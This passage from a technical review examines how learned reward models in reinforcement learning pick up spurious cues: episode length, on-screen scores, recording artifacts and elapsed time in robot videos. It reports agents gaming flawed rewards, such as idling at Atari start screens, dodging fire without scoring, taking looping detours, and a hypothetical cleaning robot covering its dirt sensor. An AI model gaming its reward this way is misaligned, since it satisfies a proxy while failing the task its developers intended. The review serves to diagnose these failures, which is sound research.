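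When the excerpts have equal length, T(B) − T(A) is zero, so the loss is the same whether c is −5, 0 or 5. The training pairs therefore don't determine the sign of c, which depends on the network's random starting weights and on side effects of fitting q. But c matters once a policy trains on the reward, because the agent can then influence how long its episodes last. The agent collects no reward after an episode ends, so continuing increases its return only if the remaining rewards add up to more than zero.

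For example, an agent that works might earn 0.3 per step and finish after 100 steps, while one that idles earns 0.1 per step until a time limit of 1,000 steps.

| Constant added to each step | Return for finishing | Return for idling | Gap between 50-step excerpts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 | 10 | Idle |
| −0.2 | 10 | −100 | 10 | Finish the task |
| −0.4 | −10 | −300 | 10 | End the episode at once, if possible |

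Discounting reduces the problem. Most reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of c per step is worth at most 100c, however long the episode. Finishing would then be worth 19 and idling 10 in the first row of the table. Adding another 0.3 to every step would make idling worth more again, at 40 compared with 38 for finishing.

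T-REX cut both excerpts in a pair to the same length, except on Enduro, where training on short excerpts produced policies that scored no points. For that game, Brown and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame. For D-REX's Atari games, Brown and colleagues cropped each trajectory at random to between 50 and 200 frames. If they drew the two lengths in a pair separately, as the description suggests, then adding a constant c to every frame's reward did affect the loss. A length difference unrelated to rank only adds noise to the gap between the two predicted returns, which raises the loss on average, so training would push the average reward towards zero.

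Equal lengths remain common. *PAWS* (2026) compares segments of fixed length because people find long trajectories hard to judge reliably. *SP3O* (2026), which trains policies on such comparisons without a reward model, treats the length L as a statistical trade-off. A judge who views N steps in total can compare N/(2L) pairs, so 10,000 steps give 100 comparisons at L = 50 but 10 at L = 500. Longer segments therefore make the estimates noisier, while shorter ones depend more on the judge's guess about what would have happened after the last step.

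### Squashing the reward to positive values

In the Atari experiments, both T-REX and D-REX kept the learned reward's scale manageable by passing it through a sigmoid before training the policy. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each extra step therefore adds to the return, even in a state that the model scored as bad.

Because of the sigmoid, the undetermined constant c also changes the ratio between rewards. Suppose the network outputs −2 for idling and 2 for good play. After the sigmoid, the rewards are 0.12 and 0.88, so good play earns about seven times as much per step as idling. If c is higher by 5, the outputs are 3 and 7 and the rewards are 0.95 and 0.999, which is close to a flat bonus for staying alive. If c is lower by 5, the rewards are 0.0009 and 0.047, a ratio of about 50. All three versions have the same loss on excerpts of equal length.

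### How far a bare survival bonus goes

D-REX learned its rewards from trajectories of a cloned player, ordered by how much noise was added to its actions. A sigmoid made these rewards positive, and because staying alive helps in most Atari games, the D-REX paper raised the possibility that positive rewards alone explained the agents' performance. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained agents in the same way but with a reward of +1 for every step, which they called the live-long baseline.

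| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX's rewards evidently contained more than a survival bonus. But on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, training on the constant reward also beat the best demonstration, even though that reward contains no information about the game. Beating the demonstrator on these games is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what good play looks like. D-REX's lead over the constant reward is more informative. It was 29% on Beam Rider, 38% on Breakout and 32% on Q\*bert.

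Brown and colleagues explained the scores of 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest by saying that an agent can prolong both games indefinitely by doing nothing. This is right for Seaquest. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) later reported an idle Seaquest game that ran for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. The explanation doesn't fit Enduro, where an idle game lasted 3,322 steps, the same as the games of agents that scored 7 or 26 points. Enduro games got much longer only at higher scores (3,888 steps at 200 points and 7,249 at 497). A more likely explanation for Enduro is that a reward of +1 per step gives a beginner the same return whatever it does, so the beginner has nothing to learn from.

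### Agents that waited at the start screen

During D-REX's development, the learned reward often gave a small positive value for merely staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it instead of playing. In response, Brown and colleagues added four 500-step do-nothing trajectories for each game and ranked them below all the others.

The D-REX paper acknowledges that adding idle trajectories and ranking them low builds in some knowledge of the task, since doing nothing may be the best policy in a very risky environment. This ranking also complicates the live-long comparison, because D-REX's success on Seaquest can't be credited to the noise ordering alone. The paper gives no scores without the added trajectories.

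These trajectories lower the reward for idling relative to playing, but the sigmoid keeps that reward positive. An agent on the start screen therefore still earns a positive reward at every step, and leaves only if it discovers that playing earns more.

### Long, indecisive games of Pong

In the T-REX experiments on Pong, the learned reward favored longer games without a clear win or loss. The twelve demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and Brown and colleagues ranked them by true score, so mistakes in the ranking can't explain this. They attributed the result to overfitting to poor demonstrations.

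The scoring of Pong suggests why poor demonstrations would have this effect. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so a game lost by 21 has 21 rallies and a game lost by 6 has 36. A longer game is usually a better result among losses but a worse one among wins, because a lopsided win is short. The demonstrations were all losses, by 15.6 points on average and by 6 at best. A reward for length therefore favors close games, and the T-REX policy lost by 2 points on average. Despite losing, it beat the best demonstration and counted as one of the method's successes.

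The loss did not directly favor length, since the excerpts were equally long. A positive average reward per step is enough to give longer games a higher return. Taking the excerpts of better games from later in the game may also have contributed.

### Bayesian REX and the no-op policy

The most detailed evidence on length comes from the 2020 paper on Bayesian REX by Brown and colleagues. The method produces many reward functions that fit the same ranking, so a developer can see where they differ. The paper used T-REX's twelve demonstrations per game, again ranked by true score.

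The method first trains a network to summarize each game state as 64 numerical features, then freezes it. A reward function is a weighted sum of those features. A random walk of 200,000 steps samples possible sets of weights, visiting those that better explain the ranking more often. To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues averaged the features of 100 games and computed the return under every sampled reward function. They reported the mean return and the fifth percentile, a lower bound that the return exceeds under 95% of the sampled reward functions.

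They noticed that good policies also played longer games, and suspected that a small positive reward at every step could add up to a high return for a long, useless game. To check, they evaluated a no-op policy, which always takes the "do nothing" action. The table compares it with policy D, the best of four partly trained agents. The returns per 1,000 steps are calculated from the reported figures.

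| Game | Policy | True score | Steps | Predicted return | Return per 1,000 steps | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 19.4 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | No-op | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | 1.0 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | No-op | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | D | 887.6 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 24.6 | 25.3 |
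| Seaquest | No-op | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 24.7 | 842.5 |
| Enduro | D | 199.8 | 3,888 | 526.2 | 135.3 | 192.9 |
| Enduro | No-op | 0 | 3,322 | 245.9 | 74.0 | −31.7 |
| Space Invaders | D | 598.2 | 848 | 150.5 | 177.4 | 63.8 |
| Space Invaders | No-op | 0 | 504 | 18.8 | 37.3 | 3.8 |

On Beam Rider, the mean reward per step was 0.0194 for policy D and 0.0010 for the no-op policy. On average, the reward functions gave playing 19 times as much reward per step as idling, but the idle game lasted 34 times as long. With a discount factor of 0.99, policy D would score far higher than the no-op policy, so the problem here comes mostly from summing undiscounted rewards over games of very different lengths.

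Seaquest is a worse case, because idling earned as much reward per step as playing. The four partly trained policies also received nearly the same reward per step, between 0.0225 and 0.0249, although their scores ranged from 339 to 888. Their predicted returns differed almost entirely because their games differed in length. The policies that PPO trained on these rewards did not learn to exploit the reward by idling. They played for about 2,200 steps and scored roughly 610 and 720 points.

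On Beam Rider, an agent trained on an earlier version of Bayesian REX learned to alternate between pressing left and right, which kept its ship between two of the enemies' lines of fire. It survived for a very long time but scored only 2.2 points in its first 2,000 steps. The final version of Bayesian REX assigned those steps a return of 28.8, compared with 36.7 for an agent trained on the true score. However, this test compared excerpts of equal length, so it removed the advantage the first agent gained by surviving longer.

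Bayesian REX may have encouraged a survival bonus by rejecting any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return. Brown and colleagues argued that this doesn't affect the fit, because shifting the rewards leaves the ranking likelihood unchanged. But adding a constant c to the reward at each step leaves the likelihood unchanged only if the trajectories are equally long. Bayesian REX compares full games, so the shift changes each gap in return by c·(T(B) − T(A)).

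### What the lower bound can detect

The lower bound exposed the no-op policy on Beam Rider because the sampled rewards for an idle step varied in sign. Their mean was +0.001, but their fifth percentile was about −0.016, which over 99,994 steps produced a bound of −1,557. The bound therefore responds to long episodes combined with uncertain rewards, which behavior other than idling can also produce.

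In Breakout, choosing policies by this bound would have meant rejecting the best one. That policy, trained on the single most probable reward, scored 401 points over 8,780 steps, but its bound was −370.2, by far the worst. No demonstration had scored above 32, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the ranked demonstrations gave no evidence about the upper rows of bricks. The no-op policy also had a higher bound than policy A (1.0 versus 0.5), although policy A scored more, at 1.9 points.

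The test failed on Seaquest, where the bound was 842.5 for doing nothing and 25.3 for policy D. Nearly all the sampled rewards gave doing nothing a high score, so the test had almost no disagreement to detect.

Adding ranked trajectories corrected the learned rewards for both games. For Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one game by the 401-point policy, ranked above the twelve demonstrations, and one no-op game, ranked below them. After they reran the random walk, the 401-point policy's bound rose to 289.1, while the no-op policy's predicted return fell from 41.2 to −5.0 and its bound to −13.5. For Seaquest, adding a single 3,000-step no-op trajectory lowered the no-op policy's predicted return from 2,471.6 to −321.7. The no-op trajectories supplied pairs in which the longer trajectory is worse, which the original data lacked, but someone had to suspect the no-op policy before adding them.

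*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier version of the work, had a more serious problem on Breakout. The no-op policy had a predicted return of 6,256 over 99,994 steps, or 0.063 per step. This was three times policy D's rate, so discounting would not have helped. The lower bound, −134.9, did reveal the problem. In the same experiment, the policy trained on the most probable reward played nine times as long as the one trained on the average reward (29,761 steps against 3,250) but scored only 7% more points.

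Other ways of measuring uncertainty did less well. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, gave the no-op policy on Seaquest a lower bound of 10,478.5. An ensemble of five T-REX networks, trained on excerpts, assigned low returns to idling, but on Breakout it also scored a 389-point policy far below a 16-point one (−5,390 against −306, relative to policy A). The better policy had played 23 times as long, so a negative average reward per step would explain this. On Beam Rider and Space Invaders, the same method favored the strong policies with long games. This pattern would be expected if the loss does not determine the sign of the constant.

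### Comparing games at equal length

In another test of Bayesian REX, one of the researchers played Space Invaders in eight styles. Two of them, hiding behind a barrier and deliberately missing, scored no points but survived for 938 and 867 steps. Their predicted returns were 83.0 and 66.0, higher than the 56.2 for shooting only every other column of aliens, which scored 315 points and lasted 728 steps. Across the eight styles, longer games had higher predicted returns, except in one pair whose lengths differed by 10 steps.

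When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps, the three players who were shooting aliens moved to the top, with total learned rewards of 47.8, 40.9 and 34.6. This comparison left out a player who sought out enemy fire and died after 266 steps. The learned reward did partly track good play, but differences in episode length had hidden this. The player who missed on purpose still earned 30.0, almost two thirds as much as the best player.

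### When survival is part of the task

On Hopper, an episode normally ends when the robot falls, and the true reward includes a bonus for each step upright. A positive constant per step is therefore correct, but its size still matters. Suppose the constant is c, and hopping forward gives c + 1 per step but ends in a fall after 600 steps, while standing still gives c per step for 1,000 steps. If c is above 1.5, standing still has the higher total reward.

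Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, trained an agent on Hopper with the same positive reward at every step, using no demonstrations and no reward learning. It reached a return of about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's and higher than behavioral cloning's. D-REX's best demonstration on Hopper had a return of 1,168, and its policy reached 2,072. The setups differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but part of any high return on Hopper comes from not falling.

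The live-long table in the D-REX paper covers only the Atari games, so how much episode length contributes to the learned reward on the robot tasks is unknown. A pure survival bonus is less likely on those tasks because Brown and colleagues subtracted the running mean from the learned reward, which cancels any constant.

T-REX's results on Hopper are more convincing in this respect because every demonstration was 1,000 steps long, whether sorted by true return or by time, so length could not predict rank. The evaluation also used distance traveled, which does not increase when the agent stands still. When demonstrations were ranked by true return, the best policy came close to the 15.9 units covered by an agent trained on the true reward.

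### When finishing early is good

The opposite error occurs in tasks that an agent should finish quickly. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's. The agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. This method doesn't rank trajectories, but treating all expert steps as better than all agent steps is much like a two-level ranking.

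One common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that the first therefore acts as a survival bonus and the second as a penalty for every step, whatever the discriminator has learned.

Their example has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, and to state 2 again before reaching the goal. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from state 1 to state 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the positive reward, natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour earns nothing for the step back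 but collects the first reward twice, so its return is higher, at 2.44, even though the discriminator identifies the wrong step perfectly.

The same thing happened in a simulation where a robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues supplied 600 demonstrations by people in virtual reality, but an agent trained on the positive reward failed completely.

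Rewards that can be positive or negative help, but the evidence on how much is mixed. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reported that such rewards can overcome both survival bias and its opposite, termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues found that they can still make agents end episodes early. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and ending the episode avoids further penalties.

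*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learned rewards, directly tests for both biases. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. The true reward is always +1 in one version of the task and always −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias does well on one version and badly on the other. On a single ordinary task, the bias may happen to improve the algorithm's performance and so go unnoticed.

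### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues traced both biases to the unstated assumption that everything after the end of an episode is worth zero. They replaced it with a learned value. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and which has its own reward r(over). The return from the last step T onward becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(over) + γ²·r(over) + …

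The discriminator can now learn from the demonstrations whether the expert tends to reach the end. Adding a constant c to the reward in every state, including the absorbing one, raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ) no matter when its episode ends, so the constant no longer affects the choice between policies. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators. The drawback, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) noted, is that the change turns a task with an end into one that runs forever, and the simulator needs extra code to represent this.

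Padding episodes with an absorbing state would work only partly for automatically ordered trajectories. If A lasts 500 steps and B lasts 800, adding 300 steps of the absorbing state to A makes the lengths equal, and c cancels. But if noise ends episodes early, the absorbing state appears mostly in the lower-ranked trajectories, so the ranking loss lowers its reward, r(over). The sign of the bias is no longer arbitrary, but the policy still learns to avoid the end of the episode, even when the task is to reach it quickly.

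## Visual artifacts

Even when all trajectories are equally long, the images can reveal their rank. Many Atari games display the score, and a player whose actions contain less noise usually has more points. A reward model that receives the whole screen could order most pairs using only the displayed score.

A visual artifact is something in the image that tracks a trajectory's rank without being what the task is about. There are three kinds:

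- **Readouts of progress**, such as scores, lives and counters, report how well the agent has done.
- **Traces of data collection**, such as the camera angle, the lighting, the background or the robot's color, depend on who or what made the recording.
- **Appearances that resemble success** come from behavior that fails but looks like behavior that works, such as a gripper closing just beside a cup.

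A developer can cover an on-screen score with a black rectangle. This doesn't work for lighting, which affects every pixel, or for a gripper near the cup, which is part of every real success.

### The displays that T-REX and D-REX hid

T-REX learned from games played by partly trained agents, ranked by true score, while D-REX learned from a cloned player's games, ranked by noise level. Both methods hid the same displays from the reward model.

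| Game | Hidden displays |
|---|---|
| All games | Score, lives left |
| Beam Rider | Sector number, enemy ships left |
| Enduro | Bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race |
| Seaquest | Divers found, oxygen meter |
| Hero (T-REX only) | Power level, inventory |

Brown and colleagues worried that the network would rely only on the on-screen score and learn, for example, to count its digits. They required that the snippet from the better game start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one, which would have made this shortcut even more reliable. Suppose that over 1,000 steps one game climbs steadily to 300 points and another to 900. A snippet that starts at step 400 of the worse game shows 120 points. Under the rule, the snippet from the better game must start at step 400 or later and show at least 360 points, whereas without it the snippet could start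 at step 100 and show only 90.

Masking a display removes useful information when the display also describes the state of the game. In Seaquest, a submarine that runs out of oxygen is lost, but a reward model can't distinguish a nearly empty tank from a full one if the oxygen meter is masked.

The masks also covered only the displays that researchers had thought to hide. In Enduro, the frame with the highest D-REX reward showed a change in lighting as the car entered a new section of the track. Heat maps of the learned rewards showed that T-REX's Enduro reward still responded to the odometer. Brown and colleagues found that D-REX's Enduro reward responded to the speedometer and its Pong reward to artifacts outside the playing field. Most of the highlighted regions were relevant, such as the ball, the paddles and nearby enemies, and the maps don't show how much the unmasked displays affected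 the trained policies.

### The score in Seaquest and Breakout

Neither paper reports what happens without the masks. The best evidence that a network will use a score display comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), in which the score was left on the screen. The researchers recorded an expert policy and trained a network to predict the true reward at each step from the last four frames, using regression rather than ranked trajectories. The true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise.

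Blurring one region of the picture at a time showed that the Breakout reward depended mostly on the position of the ball, while the Seaquest reward depended most consistently on the score display. The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect a change in the digits, but Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help with the prediction.

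When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout reward still gave the right values at the right times, but the Seaquest reward became much noisier. They then trained policies with and without the score displayed. The table gives the policies' true returns.

| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 |
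| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score lowered the return in every case, even for policies trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the screen. The drop on Seaquest from 712 to 540 is therefore weak evidence that the noisier reward did harm. Without the display, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 58% of the return of the policy trained on the true reward, up from 41% with it. The paper gives one figure per condition and no measure of spread, so chance may explain much of this. Michaud and colleagues concluded that a large change in a reward's output need not change the resulting policy much, as they had also seen in a simple grid world.

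The result for Breakout would probably not carry over to a reward trained on rankings. A one-step delay matters when the network has to predict the reward of that exact step, but it makes almost no difference in a snippet of 50 frames, nearly all of which show the current score. Detecting changes in the score would also be less useful to a model trained on rankings, because the score itself already predicts which snippet came from the better game.

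### When a truthful display misleads

A score display is a hard case for the definition of a spurious cue. Editing a recorded game to show a higher score would not make the play any better, so the display fits the definition. But an agent in an ordinary Atari game can raise the displayed score only by earning points, and as long as that holds, the display is a reliable sign of quality.

A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from an accurate score display. Suppose the learned reward at each step equals the score on the screen. An agent that scores 500 points and then hides for 10,000 steps collects 5 million in reward, while an agent that climbs steadily to 2,000 points and dies after 2,000 steps collects 2 million. The true reward at each step is the increase in the score, but a ranking of snippets doesn't clearly favor the increase over the score itself.

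The display also becomes unreliable if the agent finds a way to change it directly. For example, a cleaning robot whose reward depends on a "room clean" light might learn to cover the dirt sensor. The training trajectories would not reveal this problem if the robots in them never touched the sensor.

Finally, a visual cue that the reward model relies on may disappear. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car that learns from a human driver, whose dashboard shows a light whenever the brakes are on. A reward model could learn to reward braking only when the light is on, although the light isn't the reason for braking. If the bulb failed, the car would get no reward for stopping in front of a pedestrian.

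Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari, because a model that can see it may be able to predict the reward without learning anything complex about the game. We agree, since a method that works only with the score visible hasn't been shown to infer the task. Outside of tests, a display that is always present and can't be tampered with by the agent may be a good source of reward, but a developer who has one can program the reward directly instead of learning it from images.

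### Features that reveal who made the recording

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied artifacts that reveal a recording's source. It used adversarial imitation learning, in which the discriminator in effect ranks the demonstrator's frames above the agent's. People operated a simulated robot arm to produce 100 demonstrations of each task.

In one test, the robot had to lift a red block. The researchers changed the color of the gripper in the demonstrations so that color alone revealed each demonstration's source. The standard method performed worse, even though it randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images.

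In another test, the gripper looked the same in every episode, but the scene contained two extra blocks irrelevant to the task. Adding them cut the standard method's best return from about 165 to about 30, out of a maximum of 200. The extra blocks started in varying positions, but the discriminator had memorized all 100 layouts in the demonstrations. When Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from those layouts, the standard method did much better, which confirms that the blocks' positions had been part of the problem.

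A held-out test can detect that a discriminator has memorized layouts, but not that it relies on a difference in gripper color between the demonstrations and the agent's trajectories. The discriminator gave the training demonstrations scores close to 1 but classified 25 new demonstrations as the agent's work because their layouts were unfamiliar. If it had instead relied on an unusual gripper color shared by all the demonstrations, it would have classified the new demonstrations correctly.

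The researchers also tested a perfect detector of the source, which gave a reward of 1 to every human frame and 0 to every agent frame. Agents trained on it reached about half the return of the paper's method on the plain lifting task, and learned nothing useful when the extra blocks were present. They probably made progress on the plain task because the policy's training data included the demonstrations.

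The TRAIL method uses the first ten frames of each episode, when little or nothing relevant to the task has happened. If the discriminator can tell human frames from the agent's at that stage, it must be using something irrelevant, and the training objective penalizes it. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks, but only about 10 without random changes to the images.

In adversarial training, the discriminator relies more on irrelevant differences as the agent improves, because the agent's behavior comes to look more like the demonstrations. This doesn't happen when a reward model is trained once on a fixed set of ranked trajectories. Noise-ordered trajectories from a single simulator also share the same robot and camera, so neither can predict rank. The risk is greater when a rule ranks human recordings above a robot's attempts. The same is true when it ranks a real robot's later attempts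 above its earlier ones, because parts wear and cameras move over the weeks.

### Changes in camera and lighting

Later robot studies changed the view of an execution and measured how much the reward changed. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with expert videos from simulated and real robots. One of the rewards they tested, ReWiND, learns to predict progress from expert videos, using frame order as its main source of labels. Another, their own DiTaR, is designed to separate task-relevant changes from other visual changes. The table shows how much the rewards changed when only the view or the lighting differed.

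| Change | ReWiND, simulated | ReWiND, real | DiTaR, simulated | DiTaR, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 59.5% | 60.8% | 24.3% | 4.2% |
| Camera turned by 8° | 55.0% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 4.3% |
| Strong lighting change | 30.1% | 10.2% | 19.4% | 1.6% |

Two other video-based rewards changed by 39% to 50% in simulation and by 10% to 35% on real video. All these figures would be zero if the rewards depended only on what the robot does.

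ReWiND is more likely sensitive to the camera because it responds unpredictably to unfamiliar pictures than because it learned the camera angle as a cue. If the camera stays still during a recording, its angle can't predict which of two frames comes later, so ReWiND wouldn't learn to use it. The camera angle becomes a visual artifact only if it differs between higher-ranked and lower-ranked trajectories in the training data.

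The sensitivity is also worse when it affects frames unevenly. If a moved camera raises every reward by the same amount, this only adds a constant to each step, but uneven changes can make a good step look bad. *MARVL* (2026) reports that the raw reward from a vision-language model, which connects images with text, fluctuated drastically along a correct trajectory when the viewpoint switched at random every five steps.

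Giving a reward model information about camera geometry helps somewhat. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) added this information to a pretrained reward model and, under a changed field of view, reduced its error on a cube-picking task by about 21% compared with fine-tuning on images alone.

### Failures that look like success

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three models that score robot videos against a written instruction. ReWiND was trained on expert recordings, with each frame's position in the video as its target, and on artificially altered copies with a target of zero. GVL asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score shuffled frames without training on ranked trajectories. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically constructed progress labels.

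The test videos came from RoboArena, a project in which different robot policies attempt the same task and a person scores each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. They summed a model's rewards over each attempt and checked how often the totals ranked two attempts in the same order as the human scores. For picking and placing objects (427 tasks), the three models' rankings matched the human ones on 72% to 77% of pairs. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. The last two categories had only 30 and 47 tasks, so their figures are rough.

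Tian and colleagues concluded that the models systematically over-reward behavior that people reject. The accuracies alone don't support this, because a model that scored good attempts too low would also get pairs wrong. Summing rewards may also have favored longer attempts, especially with GVL, whose frame scores are never negative.

Individual videos give more direct evidence. In one, the researchers' own robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot had to pour nuts onto a plate and spilled some beside it, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

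These failures have at least two possible explanations. One is a visual shortcut: the model scores the appearance of progress, such as a lid approaching the table, instead of the result. The other is a missing criterion: the model was never trained to treat a collision or a spill as important. Both instructions stated the requirement, which favors a shortcut or a failure to notice the event. But ReWiND's training data consisted of successes and altered copies of them, so it may have contained no spills. Many of the human scores also reflected qualities that the instructions didn't mention, such as a stable grasp. Disagreement about these qualities is evidence of a missing criterion rather than a visual artifact.

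In a further experiment with GVL, describing common failures in words made little difference. Adding images of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks, and adding frame-by-frame rewards for a failed attempt raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. These results suggest that GVL had trouble connecting the written criteria with images, rather than only lacking the criteria. The gain from the rewards may be overstated, because the researchers selected them using human preferences from the same benchmark and don't describe excluding the example attempts from the test.

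In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested for shortcuts more directly. They labeled 1,117 videos of real robots and built comparisons in which the usual signs of success do not match the actual outcome. The robot may make the right motion without the intended effect, put an object in the wrong place, or reach the goal and then lose it. Across 27 models, the best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but the rewards during an attempt followed its progression more closely than the actual state of the task. No model's output indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment, so some errors that look like shortcuts may come from missing information.

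Tian and colleagues call for more recordings of real failures. Artificial failures are easier to produce, but they can introduce visual artifacts. Liang and colleagues point out that a model trained on perturbed successes may learn to detect the perturbation instead of the failure. For example, a model trained on rewound videos learns to give low scores to backward playback, which doesn't appear in a recording of a real failure, such as a robot dropping a cup.

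## Position in time within a video

The robot, background and camera usually stay the same within a single recording, so they cannot show which of two frames came later. Elapsed time can, which matters for a family of rewards that use the order of frames in a video of a successful attempt as a ranking.

*Rank2Reward* applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of frames from the same expert video, training the network to give the later frame a higher score. A video of 100 frames yields 4,950 such pairs without anyone judging them. Other methods train the network to predict a progress label, which is t/T for frame t of a video with T frames, so frame 30 of 100 gets 0.3. Both approaches assume that the expert gets steadily closer to the goal.

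### How a frame counter can fit the labels

A reward model could ignore the image and output the number of frames so far. This count is always higher for the later frame, so the model would order every pair correctly on any task. Matching t/T labels would also require T, the total number of frames. Frame 50 is labeled 0.5 in a 100-frame video and 0.25 in a 200-frame video, and the count alone can't produce both. But if the developers resample every video to 16 frames, the fourth frame is labeled 0.25 in all of them, and the model can match every label by dividing the count by 16.

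Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warned in *ReWiND* that a network could "cheat" by using positional embeddings, the numbers that mark each frame's place in a transformer's input. Their model therefore marks only the first frame. A network that scores single frames, like Rank2Reward's, can't count them, but it may infer the time from something in the picture, such as a moving shadow.

Learning only on the expert's path caused another problem for Rank2Reward. In a simulated maze with 20 demonstrations, the ranking gave spuriously high values to places the expert had never visited, so moving towards higher values didn't necessarily lead to the goal. The method therefore adds a discriminator, which lowers the reward for frames unlike the expert's. The ranking still helped on a real robot arm. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses only a discriminator, failed to learn to open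 a drawer, to draw or to push an object around an obstacle, and left 60% of the objects unswept in a sweeping task. Rank2Reward learned all four tasks and swept every object.

### When time and progress differ

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and each frame of a 100-frame video is labeled with the fraction of the video that has elapsed. If the robot waits from frame 30 to frame 50, the label rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while nothing changes. If it drops the cup at frame 60 and tries again, the frames with the cup back on the table rank above the earlier frames with the cup in the air. If the cup reaches the shelf at frame 80 and the camera keeps running, identical frames of the finished task get labels from 0.8 to 1.

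*SARM* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025) points out that some T-shirts need much more flattening than others before they can be folded, so a fully flattened shirt can get any progress label from 0.2 to 0.8. If half of the flattened shirts were labeled 0.2 and half 0.8, a model that used only the shirt's appearance could do no better than predict 0.5, for a squared error of 0.09. A model that predicted the fraction of the video elapsed would have no error. Besides adding noise, these labels therefore favor a model that tracks time over one that measures progress.

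Footage from before or after the task is also common. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, marked where the task began and ended in 3,156 robot recordings, and about a quarter of the frames fell outside those limits. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found that in some datasets the operators stopped recording several frames after the task was complete. They watched ten trajectories from each source to estimate where the task ended.

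### Why the usual metric misses the problem

Researchers often test these rewards with Value-Order Correlation (VOC), which measures how well the predicted values follow the order of the frames. A VOC of 1 means that the predictions rise throughout the video, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that they fall throughout. Some papers compute it from ranks and others from the values themselves, but a model that only counts frames scores 1 either way. Testing on new videos doesn't rule out frame counting if those videos also show steady success, because elapsed time predicts their frame order just as well.

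The counter can get a higher VOC than a correct model. Suppose a robot drops an object halfway through a task and recovers, and its true progress over six frames is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. A model that outputs these values has a rank-based VOC of 0.54.

A better test includes videos in which time and progress differ.

| Video | What the reward should do | What a frame counter does |
|---|---|---|
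| Steady success | Rise | Rise |
| Pause | Stay level during the pause | Rise |
| Failed attempt | End low | Rise |
| Success played backwards | Fall | Rise |
| Success with frames shuffled | Follow the content of each frame | Rise |

A model may legitimately use the direction of motion, for instance to distinguish pushing from pulling, and shuffling a video's frames destroys that information. A poor result on shuffled frames is therefore weaker evidence that the model relies on a time cue than scores that keep rising during a failed attempt.

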